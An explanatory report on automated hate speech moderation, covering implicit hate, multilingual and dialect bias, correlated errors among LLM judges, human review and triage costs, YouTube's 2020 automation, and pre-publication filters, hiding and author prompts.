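A claim that people's worth depends on the amount of melanin in their skin is racist, but it contains no slur and doesn't name a race. A system has to work out what the claim implies to recognise it as racist. Other posts depend on a stereotype, a news story or a joke that the reader already knows.

Hartmann and colleagues read a sample of 1,086 posts that were labeled hateful but that the commercial services had missed. Implicit hate accounted for 19% to 28% of each service's misses, and another 8% to 15% referred to the target by a paraphrase or an unfamiliar name. The researchers thought that 7% to 12% of the posts weren't hateful and had been mislabeled.

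LLMs encode more knowledge about the world than older classifiers, which should help. In *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection*, Brook and Markov (2025) used an LLM to write background information about a post, such as details about the people and organisations it named, and gave this to a classifier along with the post. On text, the best version raised F1 by up to three points out of 100, which is a small improvement given that some services miss more than half of the hate.

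In tests, several open-weight LLMs did worst on hate without swearing and on swearing without hate, because they treat profanity as a sign of hatred. Larger models tended to be more sensitive to swear words, and asking for step-by-step reasoning often made this worse. Llama Guard 3 did better on these posts, although it did badly on reclaimed slurs. A model that handles one kind of difficult post may therefore fail on another.

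A platform that wants to act without reviewers has difficulty setting a removal threshold for implicit hate. If it lowers the threshold to catch more insinuation, it will also remove more harmless posts that mention minorities, because the same group names raise the scores of both. If it keeps the threshold high, people who know the rules can keep attacking those minorities in polite language.

### Memes and video

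A meme can be hateful even if neither its picture nor its caption is hateful alone, as with the photograph of rats described earlier. A model may also need information about the political background. Brook and Markov found that added background helped more with memes than with text, by up to six F1 points.

Viewers in different countries also read memes differently. *Multi3Hate* (2024) presents 300 memes in five languages, with labels from people in different countries. Labels from any two countries matched on 74% of the memes on average, but American and Indian labels matched on only 67%. Five multimodal models also judged the memes, and their answers were closest to the American labels, even when the meme and the prompt were in another country's main language. A system could therefore read an Indian user's Hindi correctly and still apply an American idea of what is hateful.

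There is much less evidence on video. *MLLM Hateful Video Detection* (Liu, 2025), a student project that compared multimodal LLMs with earlier methods, explains that video is harder than text because a system has to integrate several kinds of material. Platforms such as TikTok consist almost entirely of video, so the text-only tests that dominate this research are weak evidence of how evenly their systems treat different groups.

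### Languages with little training data

Most of the studies above tested only English, for which researchers have many labelled datasets. *Multilingual Hate Speech Detection and Counterspeech Generation* (2026) lists scarce data, inaccurate translation and poor cultural fit among the obstacles to writing counterspeech in other languages. These problems also affect detection. A model trained on few examples of abuse in a language may fail to recognise its slurs. If the system translates posts into English first, the translation can replace a slur with an ordinary noun.

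Meta says its newer systems cover languages spoken by 98% of people online, but its announcement gives no accuracy figure for any of those languages. "Cover" might mean only that the software accepts text in a language. It is also unclear how Meta counts people who speak more than one language. Someone who speaks English and Tigrinya might count towards the 98% because of English, even if they post only in Tigrinya.

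*Dialectal Toxicity Detection* (2024) proposes that a system should agree with human judges, perform about equally well across languages, and give consistent ratings across the dialects of each language. This standard is more useful than Meta's 98% figure, which doesn't measure any of these.

Independent evidence gives reason to doubt that a system works equally well in every language it covers. The public classifiers in the Twitter test did far worse in Turkish than in French, but they are older and weaker than Meta's systems. Newer models have a similar problem. Researchers tested ten language models on toxic text in many languages. The models' accuracy was usually acceptable, but their ratings of a text's overall toxicity agreed poorly with those of human judges, and they had difficulty detecting subtle harm such as microaggressions.

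Meta may still have made real progress. LLMs learn from general text as well as labelled examples, so they can often handle languages for which nobody has built a hate speech dataset. Where a platform has no reviewers who speak a language, even a mediocre model may be an improvement. Meta could settle the question by publishing precision and recall for each language.

### What an average score hides

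A company can measure accuracy honestly and still miss all these errors, because average accuracy mostly reflects the largest group. Suppose a platform tests its system on 10,000 posts, 500 of them in African American English, and then updates it.

| | Posts | Correct before the update | Correct after the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard English | 9,500 | 9,310 (98%) | 9,405 (99%) |
| African American English | 500 | 350 (70%) | 300 (60%) |
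| All posts | 10,000 | 9,660 (96.6%) | 9,705 (97.05%) |

Overall accuracy rises, so the company would probably keep the update. But the system now misjudges 40% of the posts in African American English, up from 30%. A company that tested only a few hundred posts might have too few in the dialect to notice the increase.

Separate accuracy scores for each group can also mislead. Suppose a system judges 100 posts about Jewish people and 100 about disabled people, and half of each set is hateful. If its only errors are wrongly flagging ten harmless posts about Jewish people and missing ten attacks on disabled people, it is 90% accurate for both groups, but it suppresses some harmless discussion of the first and fails to protect the second. Only separate false-positive rates and recall for each group would reveal this difference.

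The labels can also hide a minority's view. If three of five annotators call a post harmless and the two who belong to the targeted group call it hateful, a majority vote labels the post harmless and counts their judgment as an error. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI describes a study in which conventional models for detecting toxic speech scored 0.95 on a common scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When the researchers accounted for disagreement among annotators, the score fell to no more than 0.73.

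### Are human reviewers less biased?

Some of these biases come from human judgment. According to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Sap and colleagues found in 2022 that annotators who held more racist beliefs tended to see attacks on Black people as less toxic and African American English as more toxic. A platform that has a person review every post therefore still makes biased decisions, which vary with the reviewer.

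A model's bias is easier to measure than a human reviewer's. Törnberg could give a model both versions of a message dozens of times and compare the answers. A human reviewer would soon notice the repetition and might answer differently. A model is also easier to correct. The prompt that taught GPT-4 to distinguish use from mention cut its wrongful flags by more than four-fifths, and a platform could apply such a change to every decision at once. Retraining thousands of reviewers would take much longer, with less certain results.

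This is a strong argument for automation, but it depends on the company looking for the right bias. Törnberg also tested the models on hiring decisions. All 19 favoured Black names over white ones in otherwise identical texts, but disfavoured people who wrote in African American English. Törnberg attributes this to developers correcting the bias that outsiders test for most often and leaving the less visible one alone. A moderation team could likewise stop its system from flagging the word "gay" and never check how it treats dialect.

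Correction can reduce human bias too. Annotators chose different labels when they were given information about dialect, and in the study of accounts of racism, rewording the community guidelines made people across the political spectrum less likely to silence those accounts. To compare automated systems with human reviewers, outsiders would need error rates for both by dialect and target group. Meta says it evaluates its models for fairness before using them, but its announcement gives no such rates for either the models or the reviewers they replace.

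## What does human review add, and could a second AI supply it?

A classifier that is wrong about most of the posts it flags can still save reviewers a lot of reading. In the Twitter test by Tonneau and colleagues, the highest-scoring 3.2% of tweets contained about half of the hateful ones. Reviewers who read only those tweets would find about one hateful tweet in every 22, compared with one in 345 if they read at random. This is called triage, where reviewers use the scores to decide what to read first and then judge for themselves what to remove.

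### How many reviewers would it take?

Tonneau and colleagues simulated triage in the eight languages of their study. The number of posts that a team can review in a day is

N = M × r × h / k

where M is the number of moderators, r the posts each of them reads per hour, h the hours each works per day, and k the number of people who judge each post. The researchers assumed 100 tweets an hour, an eight-hour day and three reviewers per tweet. A team of 300 could then review 300 × 100 × 8 / 3 = 80,000 tweets a day. If people post 2.5 million tweets a day in that language, 80,000 is 3.2% of them, so the team would see about half of the hateful ones.

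To reduce how many people see hate, the simulation ranked tweets by their hate score multiplied by log(1 + e), where e is the number of likes, replies, retweets and quotes in the first ten minutes. The logarithm stops a few viral tweets from crowding out the rest. About 67% of hateful tweets got no engagement in the first ten minutes, and the most popular 11% got 80% of the engagement with hateful tweets, so reviewers could prevent most of it by reading a small share of the tweets.

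Under this ranking, a tweet with no engagement scores zero however hateful it is, because the logarithm of 1 is zero. A threat that only its target reads may never get a like, so these reviewers would get to it last.

The simulated reviewers prevented an average of 24.5% of exposure to hateful tweets across the six languages with reported staffing. The simulation used the number of moderators that the platform reported in 2023, adjusted for the share of their work that concerns hate speech. The researchers had no view counts, so they measured exposure as engagement with hateful tweets. Reviewers made a meaningful difference in English, French and German but almost none in Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese.

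More moderators would help. Preventing 80% of exposure in English would cost about 1.3% of Twitter's annual revenue, or roughly $66 million. Doing the same in all eight languages would cost 7.9% and require about 21,700 moderators. Having people read 80% of all hateful tweets, including those that hardly anyone sees, would cost 16.6%. All these costs fall by two-thirds if one person judges each tweet instead of three.

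### The reviewers who never make mistakes

The simulation assumes that reviewers remove every hateful tweet they see. The study's own labels suggest that real reviewers would miss many. Based on the annotators' original votes, a platform that removed a tweet when two of three reviewers called it hateful would have removed only about 60% of the hateful tweets it reviewed. If that rate held for the simulated reviewers, they would prevent about 15% of exposure instead of 24.5%, and hiring more reviewers could not raise that to 80%. Clearer guidelines and discussion of difficult cases would raise the removal rate, but they take time that the cost estimate leaves out.

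Wrongful removals don't appear in the results either. Of the 80,000 tweets in the example, more than 76,000 are harmless. If reviewers wrongly removed 1% of those, they would delete about 760 tweets a day.

A smaller problem is that the simulation uses the first ten minutes of engagement both to help choose which tweets reviewers see and to measure how much exposure reviewers prevent. Reviewers can't undo likes that a tweet already has, so the early figures stand in for later engagement, which the ranking would probably predict less well.

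Tonneau and colleagues conclude that moderation without human review leaves more hate online and removes more legitimate speech. Their tests of classifiers support the claim about machines, but in their simulation they assume that people would do much better, which is plausible. A platform might reasonably ask whether something cheaper than a person could check the flags.

### A second model in the reviewer's place

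A second AI would be much cheaper than human review. The system in the earlier example, with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, flagged 12,581 of a million posts, of which only 2,610 were hateful. Having one person read each flagged post once, at 100 posts an hour and $20 an hour, would cost about $2,500. *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (Yadav, 2026) tested a commercial model that judges a comment for $0.000025, or 31 cents for all 12,581. A model a thousand times more expensive would still cost only about $300.

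Suppose the second model has 90% recall and a 5% false-positive rate, and the platform removes a post only if both models flag it. If the two models' errors are independent, the second model flags 2,349 of the 2,610 hateful posts that the first flagged, and about 499 of the 9,971 harmless ones. Precision rises from 21% to 82%. Recall falls from 90% to 81% because the second model misses some of the hateful posts the first one caught, but many platforms would accept that loss for the gain in precision.

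But independence is a strong assumption. A second model with a 5% false-positive rate would make about 50,000 errors across the million posts, and these could include all 9,971 posts that the first model wrongly flagged. In that case, the second model would approve every wrong flag and still have the false-positive rate that the platform measured in testing.

The result depends on how strongly the two models' errors are correlated. If the first model wrongly flags a share *a* of harmless posts and the second a share *b*, and φ is the correlation between their errors, the second model repeats this share of the first one's wrong flags:

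b + φ × √(b(1 − b)(1 − a)/a)

A correlation (φ) of 0 means the two models' wrong flags are independent. With *a* at 1% and *b* at 5%, φ can't exceed about 0.44, where the second model repeats every wrong flag the first one makes. The second model's recall is 90% throughout the table.

| Correlation of errors (φ) | Wrong flags that the second model repeats | Precision after both models |
|---|---|---|
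| 0 | 5% | 82% |
| 0.1 | 27% | 47% |
| 0.2 | 48% | 33% |
| 0.39 | 90% | 21% |

Even a correlation of 0.1 removes much of the benefit, and at 0.39 the second model is almost useless.

### Do different models make the same mistakes?

In several recent studies, different AI models often made the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice questions that two models had both answered wrongly. On one leaderboard, with 71 models, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On another, with 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

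Using a second model from a different company helps only a little. After adjusting for other features, models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often than models from different companies, by about two percentage points on the first leaderboard and seven on the second. More accurate models also had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Better models should therefore make fewer mistakes, but another good model may repeat a larger share of those that remain.

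Adding more models doesn't solve this. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine LLMs from seven model families judge how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other. The correct answer was whatever most of 100 human annotators had chosen. On the main dataset, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent votes that a panel is worth:

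effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

For nine judges, that is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2. Adding more judges could never raise it above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Kohli estimated that independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, which would almost never happen with independent judges.

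*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a similar result on a legal test. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

People's errors are correlated too, though apparently less. Kohli's figures for human annotators range from 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes across three datasets, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the models. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical among human forecasters. By the arithmetic above, even a correlation of 0.1 would substantially weaken a second check. Adding a human reviewer therefore doesn't guarantee independent errors, especially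 if the reviewer learned the policy from the same examples as the model.

None of these tasks is hate speech moderation, so the 0.39 does not carry over directly. Kohli's models erred on about a third of the items, while the models in the example err on a few percent of posts. *xList-Hate* points out that LLMs also disagree markedly about hate speech, which might seem to make them good checks on each other.

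However, two models can disagree often even when the second repeats all of the first's errors. Suppose the second model has a lower threshold for offence, so it wrongly flags the same 9,971 harmless posts as the first and another 40,000. The models disagree about those 40,000 posts, but the second corrects none of the first's wrong flags. A platform can check whether a second model would correct such errors by testing it only on posts that the first wrongly flagged.

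Giving the second model different information may also help. In the earlier example of the hateful leaflet, the woman's recent posts made her caption easier to interpret, so a second model that receives them could correct a first model that doesn't. Human reviewers also need such context when a single line of text doesn't show whether it is counterspeech.

### A panel chosen for its differences

*Nürnberg NLP @ GermEval Shared Task 2026* (Steigerwald, Rudolph and Albrecht, 2026) describes a panel of models that won all four parts of a German competition on harmful content, a task close to hate speech detection. The competing systems had to detect calls to action, attacks on the democratic order, several kinds of violent speech, and criminal defamation in tweets from a right-wing extremist network.

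For each part, nine models in three groups of three voted on every tweet. The groups differed in the underlying LLM, the training method or the range of categories they had learned. The researchers favoured groups that did badly on different portions of the training data. The first two groups agreed unanimously on about nine tweets in ten. The third group could change the outcome on only 3.5% to 7.1% of tweets, but dropping it in internal tests lowered the score by 2.3 to 8.3 points out of 100. Part of that loss came from having fewer voters.

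Training seems to have mattered more than error independence, which Steigerwald and colleagues call the decisive factor. Their largest model scored 20 points higher on average when they trained it on nearly 24,000 already labelled tweets than when they only gave it a prompt. They trained each model only once, so chance may explain some of the differences between panels. On violent speech, the winning score was 54.8 out of 100, on a measure that weights rare and common categories equally.

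The result does show that a team can build a useful panel if it chooses members that make different mistakes. Asking several general-purpose chatbots the same question, as in Kohli's test, is a much weaker design. But the German system worked on one language and one network, and the researchers warn that it would need new testing anywhere else. They say such systems should assist moderators.

### Passing the doubtful posts to people

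A platform could let models decide most cases and send human reviewers only those where a mistake is likely. It would need a way to identify those cases, and a model's stated confidence is a poor signal.

Wawer and Chudziak (2026), in *Knowing When to Escalate*, gave 1,000 items from a hate speech dataset to five copies of a small OpenAI model. They assigned each copy a different perspective, such as preventing harm, protecting free expression or applying the law, then compared the copies' verdicts and written reasons. They were most interested in items where the copies gave similar reasons but reached different verdicts, because this might indicate a real conflict of values.

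They then tested whether these patterns could identify the quarter of posts on which human annotators disagreed most. Given one such post and one other, the method ranked the disputed post higher 72% of the time, compared with 61% when using a single model's stated confidence and 50% by chance. The improvement is useful, but the method still misses many disputed posts. Only 41 of the 1,000 items were in the group with similar reasons and the same verdict, which the researchers consider the best candidates for automatic decisions. An ordinary stream of posts would presumably contain far more such items.

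Finding posts that people disagree about may also be the wrong goal. Yadav's test used 142,658 comments labeled for toxicity, a broader category than hate speech. The cheap model's confidence did not predict human disagreement. When it gave a comment a 97% chance of being toxic, on average only 49% of human raters thought so. Asking the model narrower questions, such as whether the comment was a threat, an insult or an attack on identity, predicted disagreement much better. When the model was undecided on several of these questions, people tended to be divided.

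Yet the model's own confidence was the better signal for limiting the harm from wrong decisions. The two goals differ because a platform doesn't always need a person to settle a disputed post. If half of all readers find a comment toxic, and the platform considers a wrongful removal ten times as bad as a missed violation, it can leave the comment up without asking anyone. A platform that wants people to settle contested questions of value should send reviewers different posts from one that wants to avoid the more harmful errors.

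Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, trained a separate small model to predict when an LLM moderator is wrong. It combines several signals, including the probabilities behind the LLM's answer and the LLM's stated confidence. In tests on several LLMs, the combination predicted those errors better than any single signal. Asking the LLM to reason step by step made it overconfident. The LLM can also answer that the evidence is insufficient or that the policy doesn't cover the case. Posts with too little evidence go to senior reviewers, and gaps in the policy go to the people who write it.

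Sending a post to a human reviewer is worthwhile when the chance of a mistake multiplied by its cost exceeds the cost of the review. In their experiments, Bachar and colleagues set the cost of a review at about 64% of the cost of an undetected mistake. If reviewers are always right, consulting one is then worthwhile only when the LLM is more than 64% likely to be wrong. For a platform that considered a mistake 20 times as costly as a review, the threshold would be 5%. The researchers estimated the cost of a mistake from the business lost when customers leave, so the harm to a person whose post is wrongly removed counts only if it drives customers away.

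All these methods have trouble catching cases where models confidently make the same mistake. When Kohli's nine judges were unanimous, they were still wrong 9% of the time, and a system that sends posts to a person only when models disagree would have missed those cases. To find these mistakes, reviewers also need to read a random sample of the posts on which the models agree.

### When YouTube sent its reviewers home

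In spring 2020, the pandemic provided a rough test of what happens when a large platform suddenly has fewer reviewers. YouTube had about 10,000 people filtering content and sent some of them home. According to YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020), it let its software remove more videos without review, rather than remove only what the remaining staff had time to check, knowing that this would delete some videos that broke no rule.

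| | January to March 2020 | April to June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 165,941 | 325,439 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% |

The removal totals come from Tubefilter (2020) and the numbers of appeals from MyJoyOnline. YouTube described the rise in removals as "more than double", but the second-quarter total is about 1.9 times the first. YouTube reinstated around 160,000 videos after appeals in the second quarter, according to Search Engine Journal, compared with about 41,000 in the first. Successful appeals rose from about seven to 14 per 1,000 removals.

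Those are only the mistakes that somebody appealed. Fewer than 3% of removals led to an appeal, and YouTube mostly didn't issue penalties for videos it removed without human review, so their owners had less reason to complain. YouTube's figure for normal times is a better indication of what reviewers contribute. Every quarter, its staff find that millions of videos flagged by the software break no rule. The software might not have deleted all of those by itself, but the number is many times larger than the 160,000 that users recovered through appeals.

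The episode doesn't isolate the effect of human review, because YouTube had fewer reviewers and also chose to remove content more readily. It accepted lower accuracy in violent extremism and child safety, where removals more than tripled. A more cautious threshold would have produced fewer wrongful removals but left more violations online. The figures also cover every kind of violation, not just hate speech, and the software is now six years old.

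Speed was the main benefit. Of the videos YouTube removed that quarter, 44% had no views and more than 70% had fewer than ten, according to Taiwan FactCheck Center's *AI執法過當 YouTube擬重增人工審查比重* (2020). Human reviewers would have struggled to remove 11 million videos that quickly. But the report gives no figures for the previous quarter, so reducing staff may not have made removal any faster.

By September, YouTube was bringing back more of its reviewers. *Filtering 'inappropriate' content is still a challenge for AI* (2020) quotes the Financial Times, which reported that the machines had been "overzealous censors". Neal Mohan, then YouTube's chief product officer, told the newspaper that machines couldn't be as precise as people, and that trained reviewers make more nuanced decisions in areas including hate speech. Only some of the reviewers returned, and machines still accounted for most removals.

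### The case against human reviewers

The human review that YouTube returned to harms some of the people who do it. In their review of earlier research, Park and colleagues list distress, burnout, anxiety and post-traumatic stress among moderators, some of whom quit as a result. Hate speech can be especially hard on reviewers who belong to the group it attacks.

Park and colleagues tested a tool that softens hateful comments before moderators read them. They had 80 people act as moderators for a fictional news site and judge 100 comments. Some saw versions that hid the name of the target group, replaced offensive expressions with milder ones, or did both and let them click to see the original. In interviews, participants described the tool as a helpful buffer, but the researchers found no difference in fatigue or negative emotion between those who used it and those who read the original comments.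 The session may have been too short to show a benefit that builds up over months. For now, though, the reliable way to protect moderators is to reduce the amount of hate speech they see.

Triage concentrates the hate that reviewers see. Reviewers who read the top-ranked 3.2% of tweets see about 16 times as much hate per hour as they would in a random sample. If a second model with independent errors filters the flagged posts first, reviewers read far fewer posts in total, but more than four in five of them are hateful.

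The work is also badly paid and hurried. Tonneau and colleagues assumed a wage of $20 an hour for English, in line with the minimum Facebook set for its American moderators in 2019. They adjusted this for local prices elsewhere, using $4.53 an hour for Arabic based on prices in Egypt. Their estimates cover only wages, not training, management or psychological support, so decent conditions would cost more than they estimated. They also assumed that moderators review 100 tweets an hour, or one every 36 seconds, based on reports that moderators handle 600 to 800 items a day. That is enough time to recognise a slur, but often too little to read a conversation or look up a political reference.

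Reviewers are inconsistent as well. In the HateBuffer experiment, people judged 75% to 80% of the comments correctly, whichever version they saw. They were not professional moderators, and the comments came from a single dataset. But trained annotators also frequently disagreed about the Twitter posts. For some categories of content, a good model may already do better than a tired contractor who has half a minute per post.

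A reviewer may also approve whatever the machine has flagged. The hypothetical reviewers in the earlier comparison with Meta's AI read all 12,581 flags and reached a precision of 68%. If they approved half of the flags without reading them, precision would drop to 30%. A person who agrees automatically repeats the machine's errors and costs much more. A company could still describe each of these decisions as human-reviewed.

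Platforms can test how well human reviewers catch a model's mistakes. When Tonneau and colleagues had people label tweets, they hid four known examples in every batch of 2,500 and sent the batch back if the annotator missed any of the hateful ones or the other violations. A platform could mix in harmless posts that its software has wrongly flagged and count how many each reviewer clears. Giving the same posts to a second model would show whether it or the reviewers are better at catching these mistakes.

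## What would it take to stop hate speech before anyone sees it?

People may read a post before a reviewer or a second model makes the right decision about it. Tonneau and colleagues estimate that a typical Twitter user with a chronological feed came across about one hateful tweet every two days in 2022. To prevent this exposure, a platform has to act before publication or within moments of it. It can block the post, hide it during further checks, or try to change the author's mind.

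### Blocking and holding posts

A pre-publication filter checks a post before it appears and can block it. Vargas Penagos (2025), in *The digital prior restraint*, points out that timing defines such a filter. Word lists, hash matching and language models all qualify if a platform runs them before a post goes live. Platforms mostly use such filters against spam, copyright infringement, terrorist material and images of child sexual abuse. TikTok applies them more widely. It says its automated system reviews uploads first and tries to find policy violations before other users see them. TikTok's overall removal figures don't show how much hate speech it stops before publication.

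British regulation is starting with material that a machine can judge with little context, such as images of child sexual abuse, which are illegal whoever posts them and whatever the caption says. Ofcom's *Statement* (2026), which the UK's online safety regulator published on November 16, recommends that certain services use hash matching against terrorist content, and software that can detect new images of child sexual abuse. In *Updates to Ofcom's Online Safety Codes of Practice*, Murray (2026), the minister for online safety, told Parliament that hash matching helps services remove illegal material before it spreads. Hateful words are harder to judge without context because they may be an attack, a quotation or a joke between friends. Ofcom's list of detection measures doesn't include hate speech, though the regulator plans to consult next spring on tools for a broader range of harms.

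A platform can also hold a doubtful post for a closer check. Without human review, the extra time mainly lets the platform use a slower, better model to check the post.

On Reddit, volunteer moderators write rules for a tool that removes posts automatically, and then spend time reviewing its removals. In *Post Guidance for Online Communities* (2024), Horta Ribeiro, West and colleagues tested running such checks while users were still writing their posts. If a draft broke a rule, Reddit showed the user a message and could refuse the post until the user fixed it. The trial covered 97,616 users in 33 communities. Those who had the feature submitted 13% fewer posts, and the automatic tool removed 34.9% fewer of theirs. They had 5.8% more posts still up after 72 hours.

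The rules in that trial were simple text patterns, such as requiring a title to end with a question mark. Removals by the moderators themselves didn't change significantly, which suggests that the feature did little about posts that needed judgment, as hate speech often does.

Live chat leaves even less time for a check. The gaming platform Roblox filters messages as players send them and shows other players hash marks in place of blocked text. Roblox's *Rethinking Chat for Fun, Gameplay, and Civility* (2026) describes a filter with three parts: rules that the company can update within minutes of a real-world event, small specialised models that check for particular kinds of violation, and very large models that now check messages the small models can't classify confidently. According to Roblox, the largest models are too slow to run on chat in real time, and their mistakes often increase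 false positives. The company reports a 20-fold reduction in missed attempts to share or request personal information, but gives no figure for hate speech.

Roblox has also begun to rewrite messages that contain profanity, so that "Hurry tf up!" becomes "Hurry up!" This works because the message means the same thing without the profanity. Rewriting can't fix a message that uses a slur in a call to drive a minority from the town, because the call remains after the slur is removed, and removing the call too would amount to deleting the message.

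Blocking prevents other people from seeing the hate speech a filter recognises, but it has less effect on what people try to say. When Roblox added warnings and time-outs for rule-breaking messages, the number of messages its filter blocked fell by 5%.

### Hiding posts

A platform can publish a post but keep it out of other people's feeds. In 2025 Ofcom proposed that services should not recommend content that shows signs of being illegal until they have reviewed it, according to Wired-Gov's *Ofcom sets out additional safety measures under the OSA regime*. The November 2026 decision, as Ofcom summarises it, is narrower and concerns illegal content in children's feeds.

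Grüning and Katsaros (2026), in *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior*, report two trials on Nextdoor, a network for neighbours who join under their real names. Each trial had 100,000 users, half of whom got the filter. In the first, in 2022, Nextdoor hid a comment only if a user had reported it and a model predicted that moderators would vote to remove it. Views of offensive comments fell by 12%, probably because people had already read many of them before anyone reported them. In the second trial, which began in November 2023, Perspective API scored posts and comments almost as soon as users created them, and Nextdoor hid those that scored 0.70 or more. Views of offensive posts fell by 95%, and views of offensive comments were about 70% lower than in the control group.

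The difference between the two trials is good evidence for acting early, but the 95% figure is harder to interpret because Perspective API scores determined both which posts to hide and which posts counted as offensive. The figure therefore leaves out hateful posts that scored below 0.70 and counts any harmless post that scored above 0.70 as a success.

Filtering did not reduce how much offensive content users wrote in either trial, although the samples were large enough to detect very small changes. Users also visited the site as often as before, so platforms have less reason to fear losing business by filtering. Grüning and Katsaros cite an earlier study of Facebook comments, in which removing a comment made its author less likely to post similar ones but hiding it made no difference. They suggest this is because Facebook told authors about removals but not about hidden comments. They haven't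 yet tested whether telling users that their posts are hidden would change what they write.

Reducing a post's reach, then, hides hate speech sooner but doesn't prevent it. The post still exists, and its author may not know that anything was wrong with it.

### Asking the author to reconsider

A prompt interrupts the author but leaves the decision to them, as Meta's alerts do. *Reconsidering Tweets* (Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico, 2021) reports a six-week experiment with 219,052 Twitter users who had each written at least one reply in English that a model scored as offensive. When users in the treatment group tried to post such a reply, Twitter showed them their text and let them send, edit or delete it. They saw at most two prompts a day, and the control group saw none.

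After a prompt, users sent 69% of replies unchanged, withdrew 9% and revised 22%. The researchers compared 100 of the revised replies with the original drafts and found that 37 were less offensive, 60 were equally offensive and three were worse. That means about 8% of prompts led to a milder reply, while about 83% led to one that appeared at least as offensive as the first draft.

Overall, the treatment group sent 6.4% fewer offensive replies than the control group. The total number of replies didn't fall, so the prompts don't seem to have discouraged people from taking part. The overall effect was modest partly because users sent about six offensive replies each during the trial but saw only about two prompts.

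The prompts also had some effect on later behaviour. In the treatment group, 12.9% fewer users wrote five or more replies that qualified for a prompt. (The paper's discussion gives 20%, but its counts, 8,232 users compared with 9,450, give the lower figure.) Other people's answers to prompted replies were slightly less likely to be offensive, at 2.9% compared with 3.1%. However, the prompts became less effective with repetition, as users cancelled 11% of replies at the first prompt and a smaller share at each later one. All three researchers worked for Twitter at the time, and they measured offensive replies in general, not hate speech.

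Prompts make a classifier's mistakes much less harmful. In the earlier example, blocking every flagged post in a million would suppress 9,971 harmless posts along with 2,610 hateful ones, whereas prompts would delay each harmless post by a few seconds. But if the people posting hate speech reacted as Twitter's users did, they would withdraw about 235 of the 2,610 hateful posts, soften about 210 and publish the rest.

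An LLM could suggest milder wording along with the prompt. In *Examining Human-AI Collaboration for Co-Writing Constructive Comments Online* (2024), 103 Indian and American participants wrote comments either alone or with an LLM that could rewrite them. The LLM's help made the comments less toxic and more constructive. But some participants felt it misrepresented their views, and their edits to its suggestions made the comments more toxic again.

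Platforms can also try to reach people before they write anything. *Celebrity messages reduce online hate and limit its spread* (Jahani, Kolic and colleagues, 2026) studied 73,136 users of X in Nigeria who had engaged with ethnic hate speech. Over 20 weeks, the researchers targeted a randomly chosen group of these users with short video ads in which Nigerian celebrities gave friendly messages. That group posted 2.5% less hate than the control group. Fewer than half of its members received a video, and the estimated reduction among those who did was 5.5%. About three-quarters of the reduction lasted for the next four months. But the group's total posting fell by 4.6%, so its members may simply have used X less. The campaign also had no clear effect on the more hateful half of the users.

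Talking with a chatbot did not have even this effect. In *Taming toxic talk*, Foote, Kumar and colleagues (2026) invited Reddit users who had recently posted toxic comments to talk with one. In an experiment with 893 people, they found no significant change in toxic behaviour over the following month.

When a prompt or message works, it prevents hate more completely than a filter does, because the writer no longer wants to publish the post and won't take it to another site. But the measured effects are small, and prompts and messages are unlikely to stop someone who is determined to post.

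### Predicting that a conversation will turn hostile

Forecasting is meant to let software intervene before anyone writes a hostile comment. After each new comment, a model uses the conversation so far to estimate how likely it is to end in personal attacks. *Conversations Gone Awry, But Then?* (2025) describes how software can warn participants or alert moderators when that estimate passes a threshold. In an argument about plans for a new mosque, for example, a warning might appear after several curt replies about parking, before the comments turn hostile. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment in which users became more civil when a tool showed them that a conversation might be going wrong.

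Forecasting models raise many false alarms because heated conversations can calm down. Kim, Nguyen and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil argue in *Wait! There's a Way Out* (2026) that existing models don't account for this possibility when deciding whether to raise an alert. Their method separates that decision from the estimate of risk, which substantially reduces false alarms without making the forecasts less accurate.

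Models also tend to do worse when they have little training data or are used on a different kind of site from the one they were trained on. *Leveraging Speech Acts for Low-Data and Cross-Domain Conversation Derailment Forecasting* (Yuan, De Kock and Leckie, 2026) improved results in both situations by training a model to use speech acts (what a comment does, such as asking, apologising or accusing). The evidence still comes from a narrow range of conversations. *Forecasting Conversation Derailments Through Generation* (2025) presents a model that writes possible continuations of a discussion, but tests it only on conversations among Wikipedia editors and in one Reddit community.

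These systems predict personal attacks, which aren't always hate speech, and they can't predict a hateful post that starts a conversation. A forecast would also be a poor reason to block someone, because the person may never write the attack. Forecasts are more useful for deciding when to show a prompt.

### What a filter can't know before publication

A filter that checks posts before publication can't use other people's reactions to them. After publication, replies may show whether readers took a slur as a joke or a threat, and user reports can draw attention to posts that the software missed. In the triage simulation by Tonneau and colleagues, likes, replies and reposts from the first ten minutes helped reviewers find the few hateful tweets that were spreading. Before publication, the author's follower count is a rough guide to reach, but the filter otherwise can't distinguish a post that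 three people will read from one that will reach a million.

A system that checks content before anyone sees it also has very little time, because people expect a chat message to arrive almost at once and a post to appear within seconds. A platform that checks posts after publication can take longer over a difficult one, but people may read it in the meantime.

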